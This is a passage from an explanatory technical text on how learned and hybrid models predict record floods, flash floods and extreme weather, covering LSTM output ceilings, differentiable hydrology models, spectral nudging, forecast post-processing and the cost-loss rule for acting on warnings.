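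## Record floods and flash floods

Record floods and flash floods are especially hard for learned river models to predict. An LSTM's output has a fixed upper limit, which a record flood may exceed. A flash flood rises and falls within hours, but most learned river models predict only the average flow for each day.

### Why an LSTM has a ceiling

An LSTM's final layer turns the outputs of its memory cells, each between −1 and 1, into a river flow. It multiplies each output h by a weight w and adds a constant b:

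flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

No term can be larger than the size of its weight, so

flow < b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

With three cells, weights of 10, −4 and 6, and a constant of 2, the predicted flow always stays below 22 mm a day, however much rain falls. Flow in mm a day is the daily volume of water divided by the catchment area. Training sets the weights, and the same ceiling then applies to every catchment.

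In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) calculated the highest flow that five LSTMs could predict after training on 196 Swiss catchments. It averaged 73 mm a day, so the networks could not reproduce the largest floods in their training data, which included one of 183 mm a day on the Chli Schliere stream in August 2005. For a catchment of 100 km², these flows would be 84 and 212 cubic metres per second.

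Flows exceeded 73 mm a day on only 66 days in the training period, about 0.01 percent of the data. A network that adjusted its weights to fit those days might do worse on the rest. Training on squared error also favours peaks that are too low, and measurements of extreme floods are often poor. Baste and colleagues could not determine which cause mattered most. The problem was not visible in the usual score, NSE, which had a median of 0.84 for the LSTMs in the test period. HBV, a water-balance model with stores for snow, soil and groundwater, reached 0.64 after separate calibration for each catchment.

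### Synthetic storms in Switzerland

Baste and colleagues tested how the networks respond to unprecedented rain by replacing the rainfall on 201 heavy-rain days in 25 catchments with larger amounts. These amounts came from design storms, which engineers use to plan infrastructure. The storms were based on the Swiss weather service's estimates of one-, three- and five-day rainfall at return periods of up to 300 years. The researchers also ran a hybrid model, in which an LSTM controls several copies of HBV, on the same storms.

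The highest flow from the LSTMs was 60 mm a day, after 304 mm of rain in one day. Even 1,000 mm a day for five days did not produce more. The table shows how much the rain and the predicted peaks increased between the 50-year and the 300-year one-day storm:

| Events | Rain | LSTM peak | Hybrid peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three with the most runoff | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| The one with the most runoff in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

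In the top row, the LSTM's predicted peak flow per millimetre of rain dropped by about 24 percent. Hydrologists generally expect this ratio to stay the same or rise in larger storms, because more of the ground becomes saturated and a larger share of the rain runs off.

Full memory cells explain only part of this behaviour. Baste and colleagues counted a cell as saturated when the tanh of its memory exceeded 0.9 in absolute value. In one-day storms, many cells stayed below that level, and heavier rain hardly changed the number. This follows from the LSTM equations, in which each day adds the product of the input gate and the cell input to the memory. Neither can exceed 1 in absolute value, so one day of rain can change the memory by at most 1, which takes an empty cell to a tanh of 0.76. Three-day storms saturated more cells.

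The gates can also block information about rainfall, because their values depend on it too. Suppose training has given one cell an input gate of σ(4 − 0.05 × rain), with rain in millimetres. The gate is 0.95 for 20 mm of rain, 0.27 for 100 mm and 0.002 for 200 mm, so the heaviest storm adds almost nothing to that cell. Baste and colleagues found that most one-day design storms never reached the memory, because the input gate filtered them out or the forget gate discarded most of the stored information.

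Larger networks and more varied data raised the ceiling, but the highest flow that the networks actually produced rose more slowly:

| Memory cells | Training data | Ceiling (mm a day) | Highest flow produced | Highest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Switzerland | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 | Switzerland and United States | 194 | 110 | 299 |

The team also tried a loss function with an extra penalty for the largest error. This raised the ceiling of the 64-cell networks to about 101 mm a day, but their predicted flows did not rise to match, and the median NSE fell to 0.75. A newer type of LSTM, with exponential functions in its gates, had a lower ceiling of 66 mm a day. Replacing the final tanh with a function that has no upper limit made training unstable.

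These experiments show how modelled flow responds to heavier rain, but they can't test its accuracy because the storms are synthetic and there are no observed floods to compare. The researchers changed the rain but not the temperature or sunshine, and they applied rainfall estimates for single weather stations to whole catchments. The hybrid's response was more plausible but may still be too weak. Its flow rises roughly in proportion to rainfall, whereas a real catchment may respond more strongly once the ground is saturated. Its highest flow, 144 mm a day, was also below that of the 2005 flood.

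### Withholding large floods from training

Tests on real floods have been kinder to the LSTM. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, used 498 American catchments and trained only on years without a flood above the local 5-year level. They then tested the models on years with larger floods. The process-based Sacramento model had the same restriction. The National Water Model did not, because the team could not recalibrate it. These are the median results for the flood years:

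| Model | NSE | Bias in the highest 2% of flows | Error in peak timing (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −17% | 0.36 |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −24% | 0.42 |
| Sacramento model | 0.66 | −31% | 0.72 |
| National Water Model 2.0 | 0.67 | −20% | 0.62 |

The LSTM's NSE was higher than in an ordinary test period (0.71) because NSE compares the errors with the river's natural variation, which is larger in flood years. The errors in its predicted peak flows are better evidence of its skill. The LSTM had the smallest average peak-flow error in every class of flood above the 5-year level except the 25-to-50-year and 50-to-100-year classes, where the National Water Model was slightly better. The evidence is weakest for the rarest floods, since only 84 of the tested catchment-years had a flood above the 100-year level.

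Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, repeated the test on 531 catchments with an LSTM, a hybrid and HBV. The LSTM was slightly better for floods between the 5-year and 25-year levels. Above the 25-year level, the LSTM and the hybrid performed about equally well, and above the 100-year level HBV performed about as well as both. For floods above the 100-year level, the typical error was close to 60 percent of the observed peak, so none of the three predicted them satisfactorily.

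This LSTM's ceiling was 83.9 mm a day, but it mattered less than the Swiss experiment might suggest, because the 5-year threshold varies by catchment, while the ceiling is the same everywhere. As with record temperatures, a local record is an easier test than a global one, since the training data may include many flows of that size from wetter places. A 100-year flood in a dry catchment, for example, might be only 30 mm a day, well below the ceiling.

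The ceiling did matter in the wet Pacific Northwest, where the hybrid model was better on floods above the 100-year level. In seven of the ten catchments with the largest errors there, floods of that size exceeded the ceiling. Training only on smaller floods had made the problem worse than it would be in practice.

The two tests show that LSTMs are generally no worse than process-based models at predicting floods larger than any on record at the same place. In Frame's paper, the Sacramento model lost accuracy faster than the LSTM, although *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper for the claim that deep networks tend to lose more accuracy on unprecedented events than well-calibrated process-based models. Song and colleagues (2024) offer better evidence for process-based equations, since a hybrid model beat an LSTM in their slightly different test.

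### Making a network conserve water

An ordinary LSTM can lose or create water, because none of its equations requires the rain that enters a catchment to leave it or stay there. In the mass-conserving LSTM that Frame and colleagues tested, each memory cell holds an amount of water in millimetres. Every day, the network does three things:

1. It divides the rain among the cells in shares that add up to 1.
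2. It moves water between cells without changing the total.
3. It releases a share of the water in each cell and keeps the rest.

Suppose two cells hold 30 and 50 mm, and the network adds 15 mm of a 20 mm rainfall to the first and 5 mm to the second. If no water moves between the cells, they now hold 45 and 55 mm. Releasing 20 percent from the first and 10 percent from the second gives 14.5 mm of outflow and leaves 85.5 mm stored, which still add up to 100 mm. The outflow from one cell represents evaporation and other losses, and does not count as river flow.

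This network's outflow has no fixed ceiling, because it is a share of the water the network holds. Frame and colleagues expected the network to handle unprecedented rain better than an ordinary LSTM, since it must store or release the excess instead of discarding it. But it did worse in the flood years. They argue that a constraint can only narrow the range of relationships a network can represent, so it helps only if it makes good weights easier to find. Errors in the rainfall data may also contribute. If gauges record 80 mm when 120 mm fell, an ordinary LSTM can learn to compensate, but a mass-conserving one cannot release the missing 40 mm.

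Li and colleagues built HydroTuring to test whether river models obey physical laws. Its 37 tests include checks that warmer air reduces runoff when rainfall is unchanged, and that the same rain entered in hourly or daily steps produces the same volume of water. Process-based models passed 76 percent of the tests that applied to them, and AI-based models passed 74 percent. One released flood-forecasting LSTM failed 6 of the 11 tests that apply to a model that outputs only runoff. A high accuracy score doesn't establish that a model obeys physical laws, since a simple model Li and colleagues built that loses 15 percent of its water still reached an NSE of 0.93 on a synthetic record.

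### Training a network through a river model

The hybrid in the Swiss and American tests keeps the equations of a water-balance model and uses a network to set its parameters. Hydrologists call this a differentiable model, because calculus can trace how each parameter affects the error. Training works as follows:

1. An LSTM takes in the weather and the catchment's attributes and outputs 210 parameters. These are 13 for each of 16 parallel copies of HBV, plus two that control how quickly the water reaches the gauge. Each parameter must stay within a set range.
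2. The copies of HBV use these parameters to calculate snow, soil water, groundwater and runoff.
3. The program averages the runoff from the copies and spreads it over the following days to represent travel time.
4. The loss compares the result with the measured flow. The training program works backwards through the water equations to find how each parameter affected the loss, then through the LSTM to find how each weight affected the parameters.

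Nobody needs to know the correct parameters in advance, because the program adjusts the network using the error in the modelled flow. In HBV, for example, a store might release a fraction k of its water each day. If the store holds 100 mm and k is 0.2, the modelled flow is 20 mm. If the gauge measured 30 mm, the squared error is 100, and it changes at a rate of 2 × (20 − 30) × 100 = −2,000 per unit of k. If increasing a network weight raises k by 0.05 per unit, the error changes at a rate of −2,000 × 0.05 = −100 per unit of that weight, so the program increases the weight to reduce the error.

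The hybrid has no ceiling on flow because nothing in the same equation limits the amount of water in the store. The LSTM still limits k, but at k = 0.2, another 100 mm of water always adds 20 mm of flow.

A hybrid also inherits the faults of its equations. In HBV, all water passes through stores that release it gradually, so rain from a cloudburst cannot run straight into the river. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues say this is probably why the LSTM did better than the hybrid in dry parts of the central United States, where short, intense storms cause much of the runoff. During heavy rain, the parameter that controls how much water passes to the lower stores also reached the end of its permitted range, so the hybrid's LSTM could not adjust it further. In two Oregon catchments, more water flowed out than was recorded as rain, either because the gauges missed rain or because the model missed melting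 snow.

In another hybrid, *QDeepGR4J*, Kapoor and Chandra (2025) first calibrate a simple water-balance model, GR4J, then feed the output of its soil store into a neural network that predicts the flow. Their earlier version did poorly on extreme flows, so the new one gives low, middle and high estimates to show the uncertainty. The order of the parts matters for record floods because a final LSTM with a linear output layer still has a ceiling on the flow it can predict, even with a water-balance model before it.

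### What daily averages hide

A daily average can make a deadly flood look moderate. If a stream carries 600 cubic metres per second for four hours and 10 for the other 20, its average for the day is 108, less than a fifth of the peak. A model trained on daily averages could predict that average perfectly and still give no indication of the dangerous peak.

A model that uses daily rainfall totals cannot directly calculate infiltration excess, the runoff from rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it. If the soil can absorb 20 mm an hour, 60 mm of rain in one hour sends 40 mm into the stream. The same 60 mm spread evenly over a day is only 2.5 mm an hour, so the soil absorbs all of it.

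In July 2025, intense overnight rain over small, steep catchments in the Texas Hill Country raised the Guadalupe River from low flow to a destructive crest within hours, according to *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026). The stream branch concerned was not monitored. A useful model for such a flood has to work in hourly steps and cover streams without gauges.

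### An hourly hybrid for the United States

Yang and colleagues extended the hybrid approach to hourly flow on more than 800,000 stretches of river. Simulating a year in hourly steps would take 8,760 steps, so their model simulates the first 351 days in daily steps to estimate the snow, soil water and groundwater. It then passes these amounts to an hourly version for the last 336 hours, for a total of 687 steps.

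The hourly version adds infiltration excess and a faster response from saturated ground. A routing scheme then moves water from one stretch of river to the next at a speed that depends on the flow. The team trained these parts together on data from 1991 to 2003 and tested them on data from 2009 to 2018.

At 2,831 gauges, the hybrid's median hourly NSE was 0.683, compared with 0.461 for version 3.0 of the National Water Model and 0.359 for LSTM-TRoute, an operational system that combines LSTMs with a river-routing model. A flood of at least the 50-year size counted as captured if the predicted peak was within 20 percent of the observed height and within three hours of the observed time. The hybrid captured 33 percent more of these floods than the National Water Model and 159 percent more than LSTM-TRoute.

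The larger figure says more about LSTM-TRoute than about LSTMs in general. On a smaller set of 492 catchments, the team also compared the hybrid with two research LSTMs that combine daily and hourly data:

| Model | Median hourly NSE | Median size of high-flow bias |
|---|---|---|
| MTS-LSTM | 0.726 | 16.8% |
| MF-LSTM | 0.716 | 15.4% |
| Hybrid | 0.710 | 13.4% |
| National Water Model 3.0 | 0.545 | 17.1% |
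| LSTM-TRoute | 0.457 | 37.9% |

The hybrid was no more skillful overall than the research LSTMs, but it was better on the rarest floods. For floods above the 100-year level, MTS-LSTM's median error was 59 percent in height and 5.5 hours in timing. The hybrid's height error was about a third lower, and its timing error was three hours. Some of this advantage may come from the hybrid's rainfall data, because the research LSTMs used a different dataset. The National Water Model and LSTM-TRoute used the same rainfall data as the hybrid.

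The flood test also does not penalise false alarms, which is another case of the forecaster's dilemma. For each observed flood, the team used the highest simulated flow within 24 hours of the peak, so floods that appeared only in the simulation did not count. The 33 percent figure shows that the hybrid caught more real floods, but a warning service would also need to know how often the hybrid predicts floods that do not occur.

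The team removed parts of the hybrid to see what each contributed. Without infiltration excess and the faster response, the median NSE barely changed (0.706 against 0.710), but errors in flood peaks grew for every class of flood, especially in small, dry catchments. Running the model only in hourly steps, with a 60-day start-up period, lowered the NSE to 0.643 because that period was too short to capture the longer build-up of snow and groundwater. For peaks above 1 mm an hour, the hourly hybrid's median error was 36 to 42 percent lower than an earlier daily version's.

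Yang and colleagues have not yet tested the hybrid model on gauges left out of training, so its accuracy on unmonitored streams like the one in Texas is unknown. They ran it on past weather records, so their results do not include the error that a rain forecast would add. The model does not represent reservoir operations. Its median NSE was only 0.343 in the driest catchments. Simulating ten years for the whole network takes about four hours on one graphics processor, so computing time would not prevent frequent updates.

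Even a large test provides little evidence about the most extreme floods. *Hapi* (2026) presents a transformer for medium-range river forecasts and includes a US test at the 500-year flood level from GloFAS, which is extrapolated to 11 times the length of the record. Persistence was the best forecast one day ahead, with an F1 score of 0.43. At two days, the transformer led by only 0.001. Half of the map cells had two or fewer such floods, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

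### Hourly forecasts from diffusion

Some of the same researchers have also built a purely data-driven hourly diffusion model, which they trained on data from 516 American river basins for 1990 to 2003 (Tkacik, 2026, *The techniques AI uses to create images can help predict floods*). Like the diffusion models for weather, it produces an ensemble of forecasts, so it shows the uncertainty that a single LSTM forecast leaves out.

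Diffusion also makes it easy to use new gauge readings. An image generator can fill in a missing part of a picture to match the rest, a technique called inpainting. Similarly, the flood model can keep the latest measured flows fixed and generate the flows for the following hours, without retraining. If a stream is rising faster than predicted, the next forecast can start from the measured flow. The model can also estimate the rainfall that probably caused a measured flood.

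According to Tkacik, the model generally outperformed the best existing hourly deep-learning models in tests on data from 2009 to 2014, including on high flows. Yang's comparison does not include this model, so the evidence does not show whether it or the hybrid predicts rare floods better. Both test periods ended years before the Texas flood.

### Urban flash floods and Groundsource

Heavy rain can flood city streets far from any river, where no gauge measures the water. Google therefore trained a separate model to predict whether a flash flood will occur instead of how much water will flow. Training required a record of past floods, but Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026) report in *Groundsource* that the existing records were too sparse, too imprecise or limited to certain regions.

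Google built its own flood archive, Groundsource, by using its language model Gemini to sort through about 5 million news articles and extract the place and date of each flood (Engadget, *Google built a flash-flood prediction tool using Gemini and old news reports*, 2026). Google Maps then supplied the boundaries of each affected area. The open dataset, released in March 2026 with Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen's *Introducing Groundsource* (2026), contains 2.6 million records from more than 150 countries.

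Many of the archive's records are only approximate. In a manual check, 60 percent had the right place and time, and 82 percent were accurate enough for practical analysis, for example by naming the right district or falling within a day of the flood's peak (ITU's *Disaster risk knowledge*). A one-day error matters because it pairs a flood with the wrong day's rain. The archive captured 85 to 100 percent of the severe floods that established monitoring systems recorded between 2020 and 2026. Severe floods attract the most news coverage, so this figure does not show how many smaller ones are missing.

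The forecasting model is an LSTM. It takes in seven days of past weather and a 24-hour forecast, and gives the probability of a flash flood at each time step, according to Google's help page *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*, which labels the model a beta version. It also uses fixed information such as building density, terrain and how quickly the soil absorbs water. Because the model outputs a probability, a ceiling on predicted river flow is not a problem, but the forecast does not show how deep the water will be.

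Each forecast covers a square of 20 × 20 km. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* attributes this limit mainly to the resolution of global data. One square can contain a whole city, while the core of a thunderstorm may be only a few kilometres wide. The forecast can prompt a city's emergency service to prepare, but it cannot show which streets are at risk. Radar nowcasts locate storms much more precisely, but only for the next few hours and only where radar exists.

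Uneven news coverage can also bias the model's probabilities. If journalists report nine in ten flash floods in one city and three in ten in another, a model trained on those reports will tend to give the second city lower probabilities for the same real risk. Comparing its forecasts with more news reports would not reveal the error, so a sound test needs independent records, such as emergency calls or water-level sensor data. When the model launched, Engadget noted the lack of concrete information about its accuracy.

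## Combining learned and physics-based weather models

Hybrid river models use a neural network to set the parameters of water-balance equations. In a hybrid weather model, the learned part may correct the physics-based model's finished forecast, steer the model as it runs, or replace some of its formulas. Messori and colleagues find that hybrids consistently improve on physics-based models alone. However, most of the studies they reviewed compare the hybrid with an uncorrected forecast, and many weather services already correct their forecasts. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from removing a known bias, which a simpler method could also do.

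### Fitting a distribution to an ensemble

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) is a widely used kind of post-processing. It takes the mean and variance of an ensemble and gives a probability distribution. For temperature this is usually a normal distribution with

mean = a + b × ensemble mean

variance = c + d × ensemble variance

Forecasters choose the four constants that give the lowest CRPS on past forecasts. The constants a and b correct the bias, and c and d correct the spread. Suppose the ensemble has a mean of 30 °C and a variance of 1, and the constants are a = 1, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 1.25. The corrected mean is 31 °C and the corrected variance is 2.25, a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. If the forecast distribution is normal, the correction raises the chance of exceeding 33 °C from 0.1 percent to 9 percent.

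In Wessel and colleagues' test on heat, EMOS lowered the threshold-weighted CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble by 11 to 12 percent, for both moderate extremes and records. However, EMOS forecast too many records, and it also forecast about 12 percent too many cases above the local 90th percentile. The researchers suggest the normal distribution gives too much probability to extreme temperatures.

### Correcting and sharpening rain forecasts

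Rain is harder to correct because many days are dry and the errors depend on terrain and storm type, so developers often use a neural network that takes in whole forecast maps. One such network reduced the RMSE of rain forecasts from WRF, a regional physics-based model, by 13 to 16 percent (Badrinath et al., 2023, reviewed by Messori and colleagues). The correction worked best on extreme events, which suggests that the lower RMSE was not just a result of smoothing.

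A network can also blend several physics-based forecasts. *Enhancing the Forecasting Capability of Multi-Model Blending Algorithms for Extreme Precipitation* (2026) tested this on heavy rain in China. For rainfall of at least 100 mm, the blend raised the threat score (also called the critical success index) above 0.1 for two types of weather system. The paper describes this as a step from "low reference value" to "certain practical utility". A score of 0.1 still means nine misses and false alarms combined for every hit.

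Downscaling turns a coarse forecast into a finer map. An average of 10 mm over a 9 km grid cell could mean 10 mm everywhere, or 90 mm over one-ninth of the cell and none elsewhere. The coarse forecast does not show which, so a generative network can produce several possible maps, using patterns learned from past rain. For East Africa, where physics-based models simulate convection poorly, Antonio and colleagues (2025) used a generative network to turn ECMWF's single forecast into an ensemble that improved on the original. Such a network can add realistic detail to a storm, but it has little information from which to predict one if the coarse forecast contains no sign of it.

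### Three and four weeks ahead

Small errors at each step add up to large biases over several weeks. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, correct them with a method called probabilistic bias correction. It takes in an ensemble, recent observations and past climate, and gives the probability that a week's weather will fall in each fifth of the local climate range:

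1. The program counts the share of ensemble members below each boundary between the fifths.
2. One learned model adjusts these shares for the place, date and boundary, based on past errors.
3. Another blends the forecast with recent observations and climatology.
4. The program averages the two results.

The researchers score the result with the ranked probability skill score. At each boundary between fifths, they take the forecast probability that the value will fall below the boundary, subtract the outcome (1 if it did, 0 if not), and square the difference. They then compare the sum of these squares with the same sum for a forecast that gives each fifth 20 percent. If a forecast gives the hottest fifth 30 percent and the others 17.5 percent each, its skill is 0.23 when the week falls in the hottest fifth and −0.18 when it falls in the coldest. Average skill at this range is much closer to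 zero.

ECMWF already corrects its subseasonal forecasts by comparing each one with hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates made with the current model. Guan and colleagues tested their method against both the raw and the corrected forecasts for 2016 to 2024:

| Variable | Raw ECMWF ensemble | With ECMWF's own correction | With the learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | below 0 | 0.07–0.10 | 26–37% above ECMWF's correction |
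| Sea-level pressure | below 0 | 0.06–0.11 | 16–32% above ECMWF's correction |
| Rain | 0.023 | near 0 | about three times the raw skill |

For temperature, ECMWF's own correction provides most of the improvement over the raw ensemble, and the learned method adds only about 0.02 to 0.04. For rain, ECMWF's correction makes the forecast worse, which partly explains why the learned method beat that correction in 98 percent of grid cells.

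The learned method does more than remove bias. By itself, the component that uses recent observations beat ECMWF's correction on every target except pressure in the fourth week. The method also works on forecasts that don't come from a physics-based model. It doubled the average skill of ECMWF's subseasonal version of AIFS, a data-driven ensemble, from 0.03.

The strongest evidence comes from ECMWF's real-time competition, the AI Weather Quest, because teams had to submit forecasts before the outcome was known. From September to November 2025, Guan and colleagues' entry came first for all three variables in both the third and fourth forecast weeks, beating 34 teams and the corrected forecasts of six weather centres. All six centres had negative skill on rain. Averaging their models gave positive skill, but the winning entry's skill, 0.06 to 0.07, was twice as high in the third week and three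 times as high in the fourth.

### When a correction weakens the signal

Guan and colleagues also scored forecasts of very heavy rain, the top 5 percent of the local climate, in large areas around recorded floods. The raw ensemble had a Brier skill of 0.04 to 0.06. ECMWF's correction reduced this to almost zero, while the learned correction raised it by 76 to 92 percent. Because the test covers only areas where a flood occurred, it can favor forecasts that predict heavy rain too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. But the learned correction also beat ECMWF's in 96 percent of grid cells in a global test that did not select for floods, so overforecasting is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

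A correction fitted to ordinary weather can fail in extreme weather if the model's errors differ there. Suppose a model predicts 5 mm of rain on days when 4 mm falls, but only 60 mm when a rare storm brings 100 mm. A correction fitted mostly to ordinary days would multiply every forecast by 0.8, which improves the small amounts but lowers the storm forecast to 48 mm.

More flexible methods can treat heavy rain differently, but they need examples of it. Random forests, which average the outcomes of similar past cases, have improved on raw ensembles for locally extreme rain in the United States, according to Messori and colleagues. But a standard random forest cannot predict more rain than the largest amount in its training data. ECMWF's subseasonal hindcasts cover 20 years, so they contain on average only one 20-year event at each place. Older forecasts would add cases, but they come from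 earlier versions of the model with different biases.

### Steering a physics-based model

Post-processing leaves the physics-based forecast itself unchanged. Spectral nudging changes the forecast while it runs, by pulling its large-scale weather toward that of a data-driven forecast. At each time step, the program adds a term to the model's equations:

rate of change of X = rate from the equations − (X in the physics-based model − X in the data-driven forecast) / τ

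X is a large-scale component of temperature or wind, and τ sets the strength of the pull. ECMWF and the Canadian weather service both use a τ of 12 hours. If the physics-based model is 2 °C warmer than the learned model over a large region, the extra term initially cools it at about 0.17 °C an hour. With no other influence, the difference would shrink to 0.7 °C after 12 hours. The physics-based model still calculates smaller features such as fronts and storm cores without this pull.

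In *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill*, Husain, Separovic and colleagues (2024) nudged Canada's GEM model toward GraphCast's forecasts. They fully nudged only features larger than 2,750 km, because GraphCast smoothed smaller ones from about the third day. Compared with GEM alone, seven-day forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere gained 11 hours of lead time in winter and 8 in summer. Tropical wind forecasts gained 26 hours or more.

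In five-day forecasts over North America, the hybrid's strongest 1 percent of winds also closely matched GEM's, while GraphCast's were about 3 metres per second too low. Nudging improved winter rain forecasts, mainly by reducing false alarms, but hardly affected summer rain, which depends less on large weather systems, so nudging is unlikely to help much with summer cloudbursts.

Canada's hybrid system is now operational, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026). The agency says its six-day forecast will be as accurate as its five-day forecast was (CHAT News Today, *Environment Canada to use AI in new weather forecasting model*, 2026). This one-day gain is larger than the 8 to 11 hours in the earlier test. However, the operational system uses a newer data-driven model, which its developers fine-tuned on Canadian analyses for 2019 to 2023 (Separovic, presentation). The GraphCast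 version in the earlier test had no such tuning.

China's weather service has tried the same method with its global model and FuXi. *An Online Spectral Nudging-Based Correction System* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hybrid matched FuXi on large-scale weather and kept the physics-based model's advantage in predicting the intensity of rain and tropical cyclones.

### What the physics contributes

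ECMWF's tests compare the hybrid with both of its parents. In Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, each of 50 IFS forecasts follows its own member of a special version of the AIFS ensemble. This preserves most of the spread, whereas pulling all 50 toward one forecast would make them too alike. These are the results for October 2025 to May 2026, with the operational AIFS ensemble for comparison:

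| | IFS ensemble | Nudged IFS ensemble | AIFS ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale tropical weather | reference | up to 2 days more lead time | similar, but better on temperature |
| Cyclone tracks | reference | 12–24 hours more lead time | 12–36 hours more lead time |
| Cyclone peak wind | 10–15 knots too weak | 10–15 knots too weak | 23–30 knots too weak |
| Wind near the ground | reference | slightly better | clearly worse |
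| Temperature near the ground | reference | slightly better | clearly better |

The hybrid gets its better tracks and large-scale weather from the data-driven model, AIFS, which predicts both at least as well on its own. The physics-based model contributes stronger winds. AIFS also has a coarser grid, so this does not prove that physical equations are necessary for strong winds. All three ensembles predicted heavy rain too rarely, and nudging the IFS made almost no difference to this.

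Nudging also reduced the number of very poor forecasts. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues, 2026) tested single forecasts made daily for 21 months and counted the six-day forecasts that had little resemblance to the actual large-scale pattern. The number fell from six to three over Europe, from 14 to nine over North America and from 12 to five over East Asia. AIFS alone had slightly fewer, so this improvement too probably comes from the data-driven model.

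For temperatures of at least 35 °C or at most −10 °C, nudging reduced the threshold-weighted error by up to 9 percent. For rain of at least 30 mm a day, it reduced the error by up to 5 percent in hills and mountains in summer. In winter the forecasts were slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. These fixed thresholds are well below record levels in many places, so the test provides little evidence about unprecedented events. If the data-driven model's forecast of an unusual large-scale pattern is wrong, nudging passes the error on to the physics-based forecast.

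The baseline was the raw IFS, so some of the gain near the ground might disappear if the IFS forecasts were post-processed. Bias correction is less likely to explain the better cyclone tracks, because tracks depend on the large-scale winds on the day.

### Feeding a regional model at its edges

A regional physics-based model needs wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at its boundaries throughout the forecast, and a data-driven global model can supply them. Xu and colleagues (2024) used Pangu-Weather to supply boundary conditions to the regional model WRF for the North China floods of July 2023. According to Messori and colleagues, the forecasts had a useful threat score for 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the American GFS supplied the boundary conditions.

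Both sets of forecasts used WRF, a physics-based model, to calculate the rain, so the extra 5.5 days came from better boundary conditions. Pangu-Weather does not predict rain. It supplied only the large-scale weather, from which WRF calculated the extreme rainfall total.

Like other studies of single disasters, this one does not measure false alarms. The gap might have been smaller if the baseline had used boundary conditions from ECMWF's model.

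### Learned parts inside the solver

A network can also replace one of the parametrisations in a physics-based model. Messori and colleagues report that in South Korea's operational model, a network that imitates the radiation scheme ran up to about 2,000 times faster than the original without significantly worsening forecasts of rain or temperature. The benefit is speed, because the network learns to copy an existing formula. If radiation took 20 percent of the computing time, even an instantaneous replacement would cut the total by only 20 percent. Forecasters could use the time saved for a finer grid or more ensemble members.

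NeuralGCM, which Google researchers developed, goes further by replacing all the parametrisations with one network. It starts from an analysis and makes each step in three stages:

1. A conventional solver calculates how the large-scale wind, temperature and moisture will change according to the equations of fluid motion.
2. For each column of air, the network estimates the additional changes from processes such as clouds, radiation and turbulence.
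3. The program adds the two sets of changes and moves the atmosphere forward.

The developers train the network through the solver, much as hydrologists train a network through a river model. The loss measures the difference between the resulting forecast and ERA5, so the network learns changes that work well with the equations over many steps. Because the network does not have to imitate an existing cloud or radiation formula, it can improve accuracy as well as speed.

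*Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* reports that NeuralGCM's ensemble was competitive with ECMWF's raw ensemble for forecasts of 1 to 15 days, on a much coarser grid of about 140 km. NeuralGCM's learned component can compensate for biases caused by the coarse grid during the forecast, so the result does not show how much of the skill comes from better physics and how much from built-in bias correction. The grid is also far too coarse to resolve cloudbursts, and the original version predicts only precipitation minus evaporation, which is not enough for a flood model that needs rainfall.

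NeuralGCM's solver keeps wind and pressure physically consistent even in unfamiliar weather, but its neural network must still estimate the effect of clouds in conditions outside its training data. Much of the rain in a record-breaking storm depends on that estimate. According to the paper introducing the model, NeuralGCM does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

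## From forecast to warning

A forecast prevents damage only if somebody acts on it in time. Whether acting is worthwhile depends on how likely the event is, what protection costs and how much damage it would prevent, so two people can read the same forecast and rightly make opposite decisions.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a shopkeeper can protect the stock against a flood at a cost C, and that protection would prevent a loss L. If the chance of a flood is p, then

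expected cost of protecting = C

expected cost of not protecting = p × L

Protecting is cheaper when C is less than p × L, so the shopkeeper should act when

p > C / L

With a cost of 10 and a loss of 100, the threshold is 10 percent. At a 30 percent chance of flooding, protecting costs 10 and doing nothing costs 30 on average. At 4 percent, doing nothing costs 4 on average, which is less than the cost of protecting. If protection would save half of the stock, the avoidable loss falls to 50 and the threshold rises to 20 percent.

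The rule depends on calibrated probabilities. An overconfident forecast gives probabilities too close to 0 or 100 percent. If the true chance is 20 percent but an ensemble with too little spread gives 5 percent, the shopkeeper does nothing, at an expected cost of 20 instead of 10. A forecast of 90 percent when the true chance is 60 percent doesn't change the shopkeeper's decision, because both are far above the threshold. But a factory that loses 80 by closing and 100 if a flood catches it open would close on that forecast, losing 80 when staying open would cost 60 on average.

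People with cheap protection therefore suffer most when low forecast probabilities understate the real chance of an event. Wessel and colleagues found this problem in the raw IFS ensemble's forecasts of record heat.

### What a yes-or-no warning is worth

Many warnings come without a probability, so users cannot apply their own threshold. *Potential economic value*, which *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) calculates from the contingency table, measures what such a warning saves:

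value = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast)

The cost without a forecast is that of protecting every day or never protecting, whichever is cheaper. As with skill, a value of 1 is perfect. A negative value means users would do better to ignore the forecast.

The town with 20 heavy-rain days in 1,000 had 14 hits, 21 false alarms and 6 misses. If each miss costs 100, the value of its warnings depends on the cost of protection:

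| Cost of protecting for a day | Total cost with the warnings | Total cost without a forecast | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 617.5 | 500 (protect every day) | −0.24 |
| 2 | 670 | 2,000 (either) | 0.68 |
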